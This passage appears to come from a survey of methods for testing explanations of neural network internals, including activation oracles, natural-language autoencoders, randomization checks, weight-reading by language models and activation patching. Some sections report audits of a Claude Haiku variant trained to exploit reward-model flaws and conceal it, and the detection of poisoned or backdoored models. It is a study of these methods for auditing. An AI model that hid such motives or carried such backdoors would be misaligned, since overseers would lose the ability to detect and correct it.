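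On a new set of invented people with shuffled facts, oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Because the facts were shuffled, the names gave no clue to the answers, so some of this information must have come from the target. In another test, the targets were 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. But for one of the three kinds of secret in the study, a method that only prompts the target did better than the oracle. The oracles also give answers they can't support, without expressing any uncertainty.

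*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that activations must contain something the input doesn't, such as a secret from fine-tuning, for a monitor with access to them to beat one that reads the transcript. Other questions can be answered by recovering the input text, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives as one reason oracles remain hard to evaluate.

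### Natural-language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this need in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a short description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the original activation. Reconstruction is usually scored with a measure like R², with reconstructed activations in place of predictions, and the paper's autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8. Both models first train on Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation, because without this step the descriptions can turn into gibberish.

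A description that allows a good reconstruction identifies the activation but may not describe it correctly, just as a barcode identifies a product without describing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this its central criticism. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an early system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers classified the same activations better than that system did.

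*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic test that used deliberately implausible practice summaries, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. After full training, 99.3% of the autoencoder's statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as accurately as one that had started from sensible summaries. The target model, Qwen 2.5 7B, is fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently.

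Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scored the descriptions on whether they revealed known facts, such as a user's occupation. They acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all of these tests, and they use the scores only to compare autoencoders with one another.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for facts that the target model, Qwen3-8B, could not report from the text. They asked it for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either input. The autoencoder therefore beats an input-only baseline that uses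 Qwen but loses to one that uses Opus, and the relevant baseline for an auditor is the strongest reader available.

Bazzani and Mossing also distinguish facts about the text from facts about what the model would have done. In their test, Qwen answers a multiple-choice question after seeing a mark beside the wrong option, and the autoencoder's description has to reveal whether the mark caused the error. The researchers know the answer because they removed the mark and asked again. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the improvements to the method raised them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done.

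### Whether verbalizers help auditors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether auditing agents could find a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's trainers had used fabricated documents about an Oxford study to teach it supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They had then taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an autoencoder could discover the motive without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

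The autoencoder began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights already held the fabricated study. When it mentioned the study, it may have been reading the activations or drawing on its own memory. Running it on activations from an ordinary Haiku would show whether memory alone was enough to produce the mention. An auditor might not mind, since the memory also came from the model under audit, but the mention is then weaker evidence that the method reads activations. Another option is to train the autoencoder on the original model and apply it to the altered one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works for lightly altered models, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only in the largest model tested.

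Autoencoders have also helped diagnose real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues, whose simulators gained nothing from three activation-reading tools, tried an input-only control on this case and three others from the same paper. They described each odd behaviour to Claude Opus without mentioning the cause, and Opus could guess the cause in all four cases. The explanation of the Russian answers is still correct, because the faulty data exists, but an auditor could have thought of it without reading any activations.

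The question is harder to answer when a model may suspect something it doesn't say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often after Claude had rewritten the test prompts to look realistic. A careful reader of the prompts might have noticed the same differences. The descriptions also changed when the researchers altered the model's internal values to make it more or less inclined to think it was being tested, even in tests where the model never mentioned the possibility. This is stronger evidence that the descriptions reflect the model, although the autoencoder may simply have detected the alteration.

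### Whether a model explains itself best

If verbalizers draw on privileged information, a model should explain itself better than another model can, even after both have had the same training for the task. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what their features represent, how their internal activations affect one another, and which input tokens influence an output. They used existing interpretability methods to obtain the correct answers. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable.

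Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when the task was to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the results of experiments on both models, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped simulators slightly more than explanations from models in another family, but they hadn't trained the explainers for the task.

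These results may be compatible, because the tasks differ. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing how the target behaves, which an outside model can learn from examples. Describing a feature requires reading a vector from inside the target, and a copy of the target already represents things in the same format. This shared format, rather than any awareness a model has of its own workings, could explain part of the advantage that Li, Guo and colleagues found.

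## Scrambling the model to see whether the explanation changes

Withholding the target model can change how the explainer responds as well as what information it has. The language model that Li and colleagues tested without activations lost points partly because it gave long answers or refused. An auditor can avoid this by leaving the prompt as it was and destroying what the target model has learned. In the hospital example, the auditor shuffles the network's weights, runs the damaged network on the same twenty X-rays, and gives the explainer the new outputs. If the explainer still proposes that the network flags visible air around the lung, its first explanation didn't depend on anything the network had learned.

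### Randomization tests

The test comes from research on *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Adebayo and colleagues argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a network's weights encode what it has learned, so a map has to depend on the weights if it is to help anyone find faults. Their example is a model with two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

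One way to explain this model is to report how sensitive its output is to each input, which is (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and −1, the explanation is that the first input raises the output and the second lowers it. Replacing the weights with −0.5 and 2 reverses the explanation, as it should. A method that rated the inputs by their size, x₁ and x₂, would give the same explanation for both models.

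Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, either all at once, progressively, or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, also describes a second test in which they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. The maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the labels, although both methods had done well on other measures of quality.

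Whether a method passes can depend on the images used in the test. If an image contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used images that each contained a digit and a shape. It trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and compared both with a random network. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because its maps highlighted the object each trained network had to name.

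Their design also suggests a better control for the hospital. A scrambled network may flag every image or none, and any explainer that reads the verdicts will detect this. The auditor could instead substitute a working network trained on the same X-rays to detect pacemakers. An explainer that uses the verdicts should then mention pacemakers, while one that relies on medical knowledge may keep describing collapsed lungs.

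If the explanation changes, the auditor knows only that it depends on something in the weights, and it may still be wrong.

### Feature labels from random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to feature labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature. They scored most of the explanations by *fuzzing*, a substitute for the simulator score that takes less compute. In fuzzing, a language model reads the explanation and some text with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

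They repeated the procedure on several altered versions of each model. In one of them, they kept the trained weights but replaced the vector that represents each token with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. These are the results for the largest model:

| Version of Pythia 6.9B | What remains of training | Does a token always get the same vector? | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
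| Trained | everything | yes | well above chance |
| Random weights, trained token vectors | token vectors only | yes | similar to trained |
| Random weights throughout | only the average size and spread of the weights | yes | similar to trained |
| Before the first training step | nothing | yes | similar to trained |
| Trained, with noise for token vectors | everything but the token vectors | no | near chance |

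The score depends on whether each token has a consistent vector and hardly at all on whether the model has learned anything. Sixteen randomly chosen features of the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, averaging 0.85. When noise replaced the token vectors, typical scores were about 0.5.

In a model whose weights were all random, one feature activated on "Stark" in the place name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The explainer described it as responding to nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. The feature responds to a piece of a word, and the explainer added the idea of people or entities with authority.

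Random layers can preserve structure already in text. Suppose each token's vector is a sum of a few patterns, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the patterns and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the patterns but not z, so each vector is still a sum of a few patterns, and a sparse autoencoder can still find them. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

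A label for a random model can therefore be true. For example, one feature of an untrained Pythia responds to the word "papers". But a high score for such a label is not evidence that the model learned to represent academic writing, or anything else. The same applies to trained models, where a feature for the word "black" scored 0.99, one of the best scores in the sample.

Heap and colleagues still found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and also scored highly. One of these, a feature for numbers used as identifiers or references (house numbers in addresses, for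 example), scored 0.96. Such features are better evidence of learning than an average over all features.

The result also depends on the model. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found that scores of this type distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

### Scores that do separate trained from random models

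Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a wider range of scores in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 1B, using both the finished model and the model before training.

The explanation scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. Two other scores were clearly higher. In *sparse probing*, a program looks for a single feature that predicts a category the researchers chose in advance, such as a person's profession in a short biography. The other score, *spurious correlation removal*, starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. A program deletes the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier then recognises the professions in a balanced set:

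score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) ÷ (best achievable accuracy − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 74% and a classifier trained directly on the professions reaches 95%, the score is 14 ÷ 35, or 0.4.

In both tests, the researchers fix the concept before they look at the features. An explainer that writes labels can choose whatever concept fits, and a feature for "papers" is easy to fit. This probably explains much of the difference in how well the scores separate the two models.

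The random baseline is necessary even when the concept is fixed in advance. When Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on all the activations in the layer, instead of on single features, accuracy was 94% for the trained model and 84% for the random one. Most of that accuracy is available from the words in the text without any learning by Pythia, though someone who saw only the 94% might conclude that Pythia had learned to recognise professions and topics.

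Another of their scores was higher for the random model. It measures how much more deleting one category's features harms that category's classifier than the other classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding much from this result, because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy and the score was designed for comparing autoencoders on one model. A random baseline is useful only if the score measures the same thing for both models.

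### Networks printed as numbers

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra can read and write the weights of neural networks directly. They gave it the weights of small networks as text, and it named the game a network had been trained to play or the shape an image generator drew. It also wrote working networks and repaired faulty ones. But it could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user.

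An explainer that is given a network's weights but no inputs or outputs can get information about the task only from the weights, the prompt and its own training. A network that takes 32 × 32 colour images and has ten outputs already resembles thousands of published networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested how far such resemblances explain the answers. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five datasets and gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks, and the prompt did not name the datasets or classes. Ahmed also made two altered copies of one CIFAR-10 network. The first has its outputs moved to different positions, which leaves the network's ability to classify images intact. The second has the values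 within each block of weights shuffled, which destroys that ability.

| Weights given to Opus | Network's accuracy | Opus's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Shuffled | 8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |

Opus gave the same answer for the shuffled network and did not notice the shuffling. It wrote that its guess relied partly on CIFAR-10 being the most common dataset. But it had read something from the weights, because it correctly reported that a pattern in the last layer was now missing, and its confidence fell. It still claimed that the weights indicated natural colour images. Its evidence was an imbalance between colours that was large in three of the sixteen first-layer filters before shuffling and in two after.

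The pattern it missed is a contrast between vehicles and animals. In the usual CIFAR-10 order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and outputs 2 to 7 are animals, and the weights leading to the two groups tend to have opposite signs. In the reordered network, Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found the contrast at these new positions, but concluded that the groups matched the standard order. It then interpreted nine pairs of classes and got every one wrong. For example, it identified the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse.

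Reordering is a more informative control than shuffling. Shuffling removes the structure a reader needs, so even a perfect reader would have nothing to report. The reordered network still computes everything the original did, and only the link between positions and names has changed. A reader who followed the computation from the image to output 4 would have found a vehicle there.

When Ahmed asked Opus to name each class of two unaltered CIFAR-10 networks, it got all ten right both times. In one answer, it explained that the weights show which classes pair up but not which member of a pair is which, so it had used the dataset's standard class order to decide. A perfect score on a famous dataset can therefore largely reflect what the explainer remembers about the dataset.

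Opus had more trouble with less familiar data. When it explained a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it described six animals and was 70% confident that the images were animal photographs. It found a feature for dark green that favoured one output, and called that output "frog". The feature was real and did favour that output, but the class was trees. Opus also mislabelled buildings and roads as cats and dogs.

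Ahmed had stopped training a second satellite network after three steps. Its accuracy was 36%, slightly worse than always choosing the most common class. Opus gave a generic list of six landscape types for this network, which it described as a guess from prior knowledge. Four matched real classes, but none was at the right output. Counting matching names would score Opus higher on this almost untrained network than on a nearly perfect one, so the count clearly doesn't measure how well Opus reads networks.

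Some of its other inferences did come from the numbers. It worked out that barely trained networks had taken about three training steps, because a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step had fallen to about 0.73, or 0.9³. Given a network for handwritten Japanese characters, it recognised that the images had no colour, even though the prompt described the input as red, green and blue. But it then wrongly identified the dataset as MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits.

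Most of these results, including those for both altered networks, come from single runs with one explainer. Ahmed also notes that following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader. The experiment is good evidence of how Opus reached these answers, but weaker evidence of what language models can do with weights in general.

### Games recognised from their weights

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, got better results in a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute. They gave several language models the weights of the original report's four game-playing networks, then shuffled the weights within each matrix and repeated the test.

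| Explainer | Correct, trained weights | Correct, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 | chance level |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 | chance level |
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 | 17 of 116 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (games and shapes) | 11 of 28 | 4 of 14 |

Astra and Opus clearly used the weights. Qwen also got some information from them, since it was right 38% of the time with trained weights and 15% with shuffled ones. DeepSeek's rates of 39% and 29% are too close to tell apart with so few runs. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Its 39% alone doesn't show how much of its accuracy came from guessing.

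Astra and Opus mostly read the first layer. Each network takes a 10 × 10 board as input, and the prompt labels what each group of inputs represents, such as the player, moving objects or rewards. Every first-layer weight therefore belongs to a known square and kind of object. If no reward ever appears on a square during training, the weights for rewards on that square keep their small starting values. Plotting the size of the weights shows where things appeared, and a person can easily spot the row where the paddle moves in Breakout, but shuffling erases this pattern.

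This exposes a limit of the randomization test. The weights shown in the picture are a record of the training data. A square can have large weights because objects often appeared there, even if the trained network makes little use of those weights. An explainer that reads the picture will pass the test because its answer depends on the trained weights, but that answer may describe the game the network was trained on rather than how the network plays.

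Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the original report and asked Astra about each one three times. Astra always recovered the layout. One network had learned Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes, and Astra named the game every time. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network with less training had used only six of the holes, and Astra identified exactly those six, which it could not have worked out from general knowledge of the game.

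Astra mostly missed the rules that don't involve position. In this version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by doing nothing, but Astra said the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a ship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement almost exactly, but it never identified the ship as the source of the shots and called the game Frogger in all three runs. In one of the three runs on the last game, it did infer that "up" and "down" fire shots, because these actions had strong weights even though the player never leaves the middle row. An auditor would usually care more about what the actions do than about the layout.

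### A network turned back into code

Goworek and colleagues also tested a much more demanding kind of explanation. They asked Astra and Opus 5.5, working separately, to translate a network that plays Breakout into a Python program. Astra had written the network's weights. Both models could analyse the weights with code, but they were not allowed to run the network or simulate the game.

The two programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both use two of the network's units to track the ball's direction and four to predict where it will land, then move the paddle there. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the network. Neither program uses information about the bricks, because the network doesn't. A description based on general knowledge of Breakout would probably have mentioned bricks.

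The strongest evidence comes from replacing the target model. Goworek and colleagues gave both explainers the same task with three other networks written by language models, which scored 336, 14 and 1, compared with about 503 for Astra's. The resulting programs changed with the network and again matched its moves in every state tested, including the bad ones. An explainer that relied on knowing how to play Breakout would have written a program that played better than the network scoring 1.

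However, these networks are unusually easy to read. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Its units behave like switches, so the network is already close to being a program. Ordinary training produces networks that use nearly every weight, and the experiment does not show that anyone could translate one of those.

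### Why the two studies differ

The choice of explainer can't be the main reason, because Opus 5.5 named every game in one study and mistook satellite images for animals in the other. The game prompt gave it more help by identifying the kinds of object on the board, while Ahmed's prompt specified only that the inputs were red, green and blue.

The networks also store information differently. In the game networks, each square of the board has its own first-layer weights, so a reader can see the layout directly from those weights. Ahmed's networks slide small filters across the whole image. A reader can see from the first layer which colours and edges a filter responds to, but has to combine several layers to identify a forest or a truck. Opus reported in its answers that it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled those in between. The explainers that translated the Breakout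 networks could use Python to combine layers, and they had far fewer active weights to follow.

The controls differ in strength too. Goworek and colleagues shuffled weights, which is enough to show that an answer depends on them. If Ahmed had done only that, Opus would have looked more reliable. Its guess on the shuffled network passed under Ahmed's scoring rules because it gave 45% confidence, below the 50% cutoff. Ahmed also reordered the outputs, which showed that the class names came from memory.

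The findings themselves are compatible. In both studies, the explainer read real structure close to the inputs or outputs and then matched it to something familiar. Another replication with Claude, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), found a similar split. Claude could read structure that it recognised or could construct itself, such as the inputs a game-playing network depends on, but fell back on prior knowledge when asked what data a network had learned from.

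### Picking out a poisoned model

An explainer can also detect a difference between two models without understanding it. Goworek and colleagues poisoned small language models by training them to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave Astra, which had no tools for running code, the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one, and asked which was poisoned.

Astra was right in all ten runs when the poison was present throughout training, and in seven of ten when it was added only at the end. Guessing would get at least seven right about one time in six. In a harder test, Astra had to say which of two small add-ons to a language model was malicious. It was right in 23 of 32 cases, which guessing would match or beat only about one time in a hundred. It did no better than chance with add-ons that misbehaved only after a keyword.

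It never found the keyword or described the harmful behaviour. In the ten perfect runs, it mistook the keyword for rare tokens whose vectors had changed in the poisoned model. The vectors probably changed because the gibberish contained those tokens. Its verdict depended on a real difference between the models, so replacing the poisoned model would have changed the verdict, but its explanation was still wrong.

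### A weight reader that ignored the weights

An explainer trained to read weights may not use them. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to predict the outputs of tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights each. The language model received a different transformer at every training step, so it could not succeed by memorising one.

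In one experiment, the explainer had to carry out a block of the transformer in a single pass. The block takes a vector h, computes a correction from it using the block's weights, and adds the two:

output = h + correction(h)

The explainer's accuracy stopped improving at 45% on a task with ten possible answers. Kabra and colleagues then built a classifier that used only h and ignored the block's weights, and it was right 45.1% of the time. The correction often doesn't change the top answer, so the explainer could do just as well by skipping it. Shuffling the block's weights would have revealed this shortcut, because an explainer that ignores the weights gives the same answers after they are shuffled.

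Kabra and colleagues solved the problem by having the explainer perform one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time and using ordinary code to combine the results. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. The explainer can no longer skip the weights, because the result of each multiplication depends on them.

They also trained a version to answer questions about unusual weights, such as whether a transformer has a shortcut for particular inputs. They used its answers to detect hidden backdoors, which were not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on four kinds of backdoor. A simple statistical detector scored 0.93 on one kind and 0.45 on another, so the explainer is more dependable across kinds. Kabra and colleagues caution that the explainer detects statistical traces of a backdoor, not the mechanism. Starting from the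 version that had learned to do the multiplications made the explainer worse overall, which fits this interpretation.

### Changes that should leave the explanation alone

The opposite test changes the weights but not what the network does, as Liu and Yang did by reordering neurons. A correct account of the network's behaviour should stay the same, while an explainer that has memorised where something is in a published model will give the wrong location.

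*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 tasks on reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. It generates new networks from random seeds, then reorders or rotates their internal values in ways that preserve the outputs. In the ten reading tasks, an agent can analyse the weights with numerical tools but cannot run the network, and software monitors its calculations for attempts to do so. These tasks include identifying the environment in which a network was trained and the concept a language model learned from extra training.

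| Agent | Score on reading tasks (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.928 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 |

Marasini and colleagues call these scores lower bounds, because any run that the monitoring software flags counts as zero until someone reviews it. Their precautions rule out memorised positions and hidden test runs as explanations for a high score, but not a good guess from the task description, since all of these scores are for networks with their learned content intact. Running the same ten tasks on shuffled weights would show how much of each score an agent can get by guessing.

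## Testing claims about internal parts by intervention

A label can fit a neuron's activations perfectly and still be wrong about what the neuron does. Suppose the auditor opens the hospital's network and finds three neurons that are active on exactly the X-rays that show a drain. "Responds to chest drains" is true of all three. The network multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds the results to the score for flagging the image:

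| Neuron | Activation if a drain is visible | Weight | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +4 | raises it by 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | none |
| C | 1 | −1 | lowers it by 1 |

Neuron A drives the shortcut, B does nothing, and C works against it. The auditor can't distinguish them from records of when they are active, and has to change each neuron's activation and see what happens to the output.

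GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts "Mary" when given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". Three of its attention heads, which researchers call name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its probability. Two others attend to names in a similar way but lower the probability of the name they attend to, so the description "attends to the recipient's name" could fit heads with opposite effects. Barez and colleagues note that researchers in the late 2010s catalogued a great deal of information present in activations, and they urge care about what its presence alone shows.

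### False alarms and misses

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons by recording the neurons' activations and by changing them. They sampled 300 explanations from the roughly 1,700 with a simulator score of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6% of the whole set. OpenAI's announcement had counted just over 1,000 explanations with such scores.

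For the first test, they treated each explanation as a prediction that the neuron is active on all text that fits it and on no other text. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To find misses, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation. They summarised the results with two figures:

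precision = fitting phrases that activate the neuron ÷ all fitting phrases tested

recall = activating phrases that fit the explanation ÷ all activating phrases tested

Average precision was 0.64, so the neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the phrases that should have activated it. Average recall was 0.50, so the explanation missed half of the phrases that did activate it. F1, which combines the two figures, was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. Within this top group, the simulator score did not predict quality, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

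GPT-4 incorrectly explained one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron responded to days only when they followed the word "on", and it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Another neuron, described as responding to words for small or minor changes, was about as active on words for big or major ones.

Simulator scores miss such errors because, as in the "don't stop" example, the test text seldom contains the cases that would expose them. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron is active only on "2000". GPT-4's scores came from five texts with very high activations and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. So this half-wrong explanation would nearly always get a perfect score.

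Vague wording also makes the explanations harder to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". For example, "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover pizza ingredients, Italian food in general, or both, and the error rate depends on which reading the tester adopts.

Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from neuron activations whether a text fitted an explanation. F1 was 0.60 with the explained neuron and 0.29 with one random neuron. It rose to 0.73 with the sixteen neurons whose explanations were most similar, only slightly above the 0.69 reached with sixteen random neurons.

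### Swapping activations between inputs

For the second test, Huang and colleagues used *activation patching*, which replaces the activation of one part of a network with the activation it had on a different input. If some neurons represent years, the test works like this:

1. Choose a task that depends on the year and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
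2. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neurons' activations.
3. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

They applied this to six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks per concept and 256 input pairs per task. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they patched increasing shares of the neurons in a layer or group of layers, starting with those that GPT-4's explanations and scores most strongly linked to the concept. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons and with neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words in the test sentences.

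Huang and colleagues found that, on most tasks, patching the neurons picked by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as patching random ones. Neurons picked by explanations about numbers did better than random, but much worse than neurons picked by tracking the words. Patching every neuron in the tested layers did change the answers, so the information was somewhere in those layers, but they found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

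A neuron can fail this test even if its explanation is correct. A neuron that is equally active on every year does respond to years, but its activation is the same for 2000 and 2023, so swapping one activation for the other changes nothing. Only neurons whose activation differs between years can pass. But the neurons that tracked the words did much better on the same test, so its difficulty doesn't fully explain the poor result for GPT-4's choices.

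### Scores that notice a label is too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found a systematic reason why high simulator scores and low F1 can go together. They put 18 ways of scoring an explanation into one mathematical framework and compared how each treats explanations that are too broad or too narrow. In a small example, a neuron is active on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

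| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. For a neuron that responds to pets, the explanation "animal" has the same recall as "pet", and "dog" has the same precision, but both have lower overlap.

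Two sanity checks can test any score used to rate explanations. Each starts with a correct explanation and the list of inputs that fit it. One check deletes half of the list at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. The other doubles the list with random inputs, as if the explanation were too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks, including F1, overlap and correlation.

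Correlation passed only when the inputs were a random sample. Doubling the list lowered the score for 99.9% of neurons with the random sample, but for only 60% when half the inputs were those with the highest activations, as in the usual simulator score. Most inputs in such a test activate the neuron, so the test measures little besides recall. An auditor who sees a high simulator score therefore needs to know how the test inputs were chosen.

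Oikarinen and colleagues say their checks are necessary but not sufficient. Their framework also covers only explanations of what activates a unit, so even a perfect score would not distinguish between neurons A, B and C.

### Describing a feature by its effect on outputs

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue that a description should cover both what activates a feature and what the feature does. One example is a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and makes words about war more likely. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact suggests alone.

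They tried two ways of finding out what a feature promotes. *Vocabulary projection* computes

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where v is the feature's vector, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns its last activations into a score for every token. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. This takes a single multiplication, but it isn't an intervention, because it leaves out everything that later layers might do with the feature. The other method, *token change*, sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini writes a description from the resulting list of tokens.

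To test the descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature while the model wrote short texts, then did the same with two random features. A language model read the description and picked the set of texts that matched it. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on outputs generally did better on this test, while the usual descriptions based on activating text did better at predicting what activates a feature. The gaps were as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined the sources usually did best on both tests.

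The researchers also compared the two types of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output description was more general or the two complemented each other, as in the war example.

Descriptions based on outputs can also help find text that activates features that seem dead because nothing in a dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and wrote prompts using the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features in one type of autoencoder and 9% in another.

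The output test is noisy, and even the best descriptions identified the right texts only about 66% of the time for one type of feature and 45–50% for another. The input test lets through descriptions that are too narrow, such as "dog" for the pet neuron, because it requires only that matching sentences activate the feature more on average than neutral ones.

### MAIA and agents that run experiments

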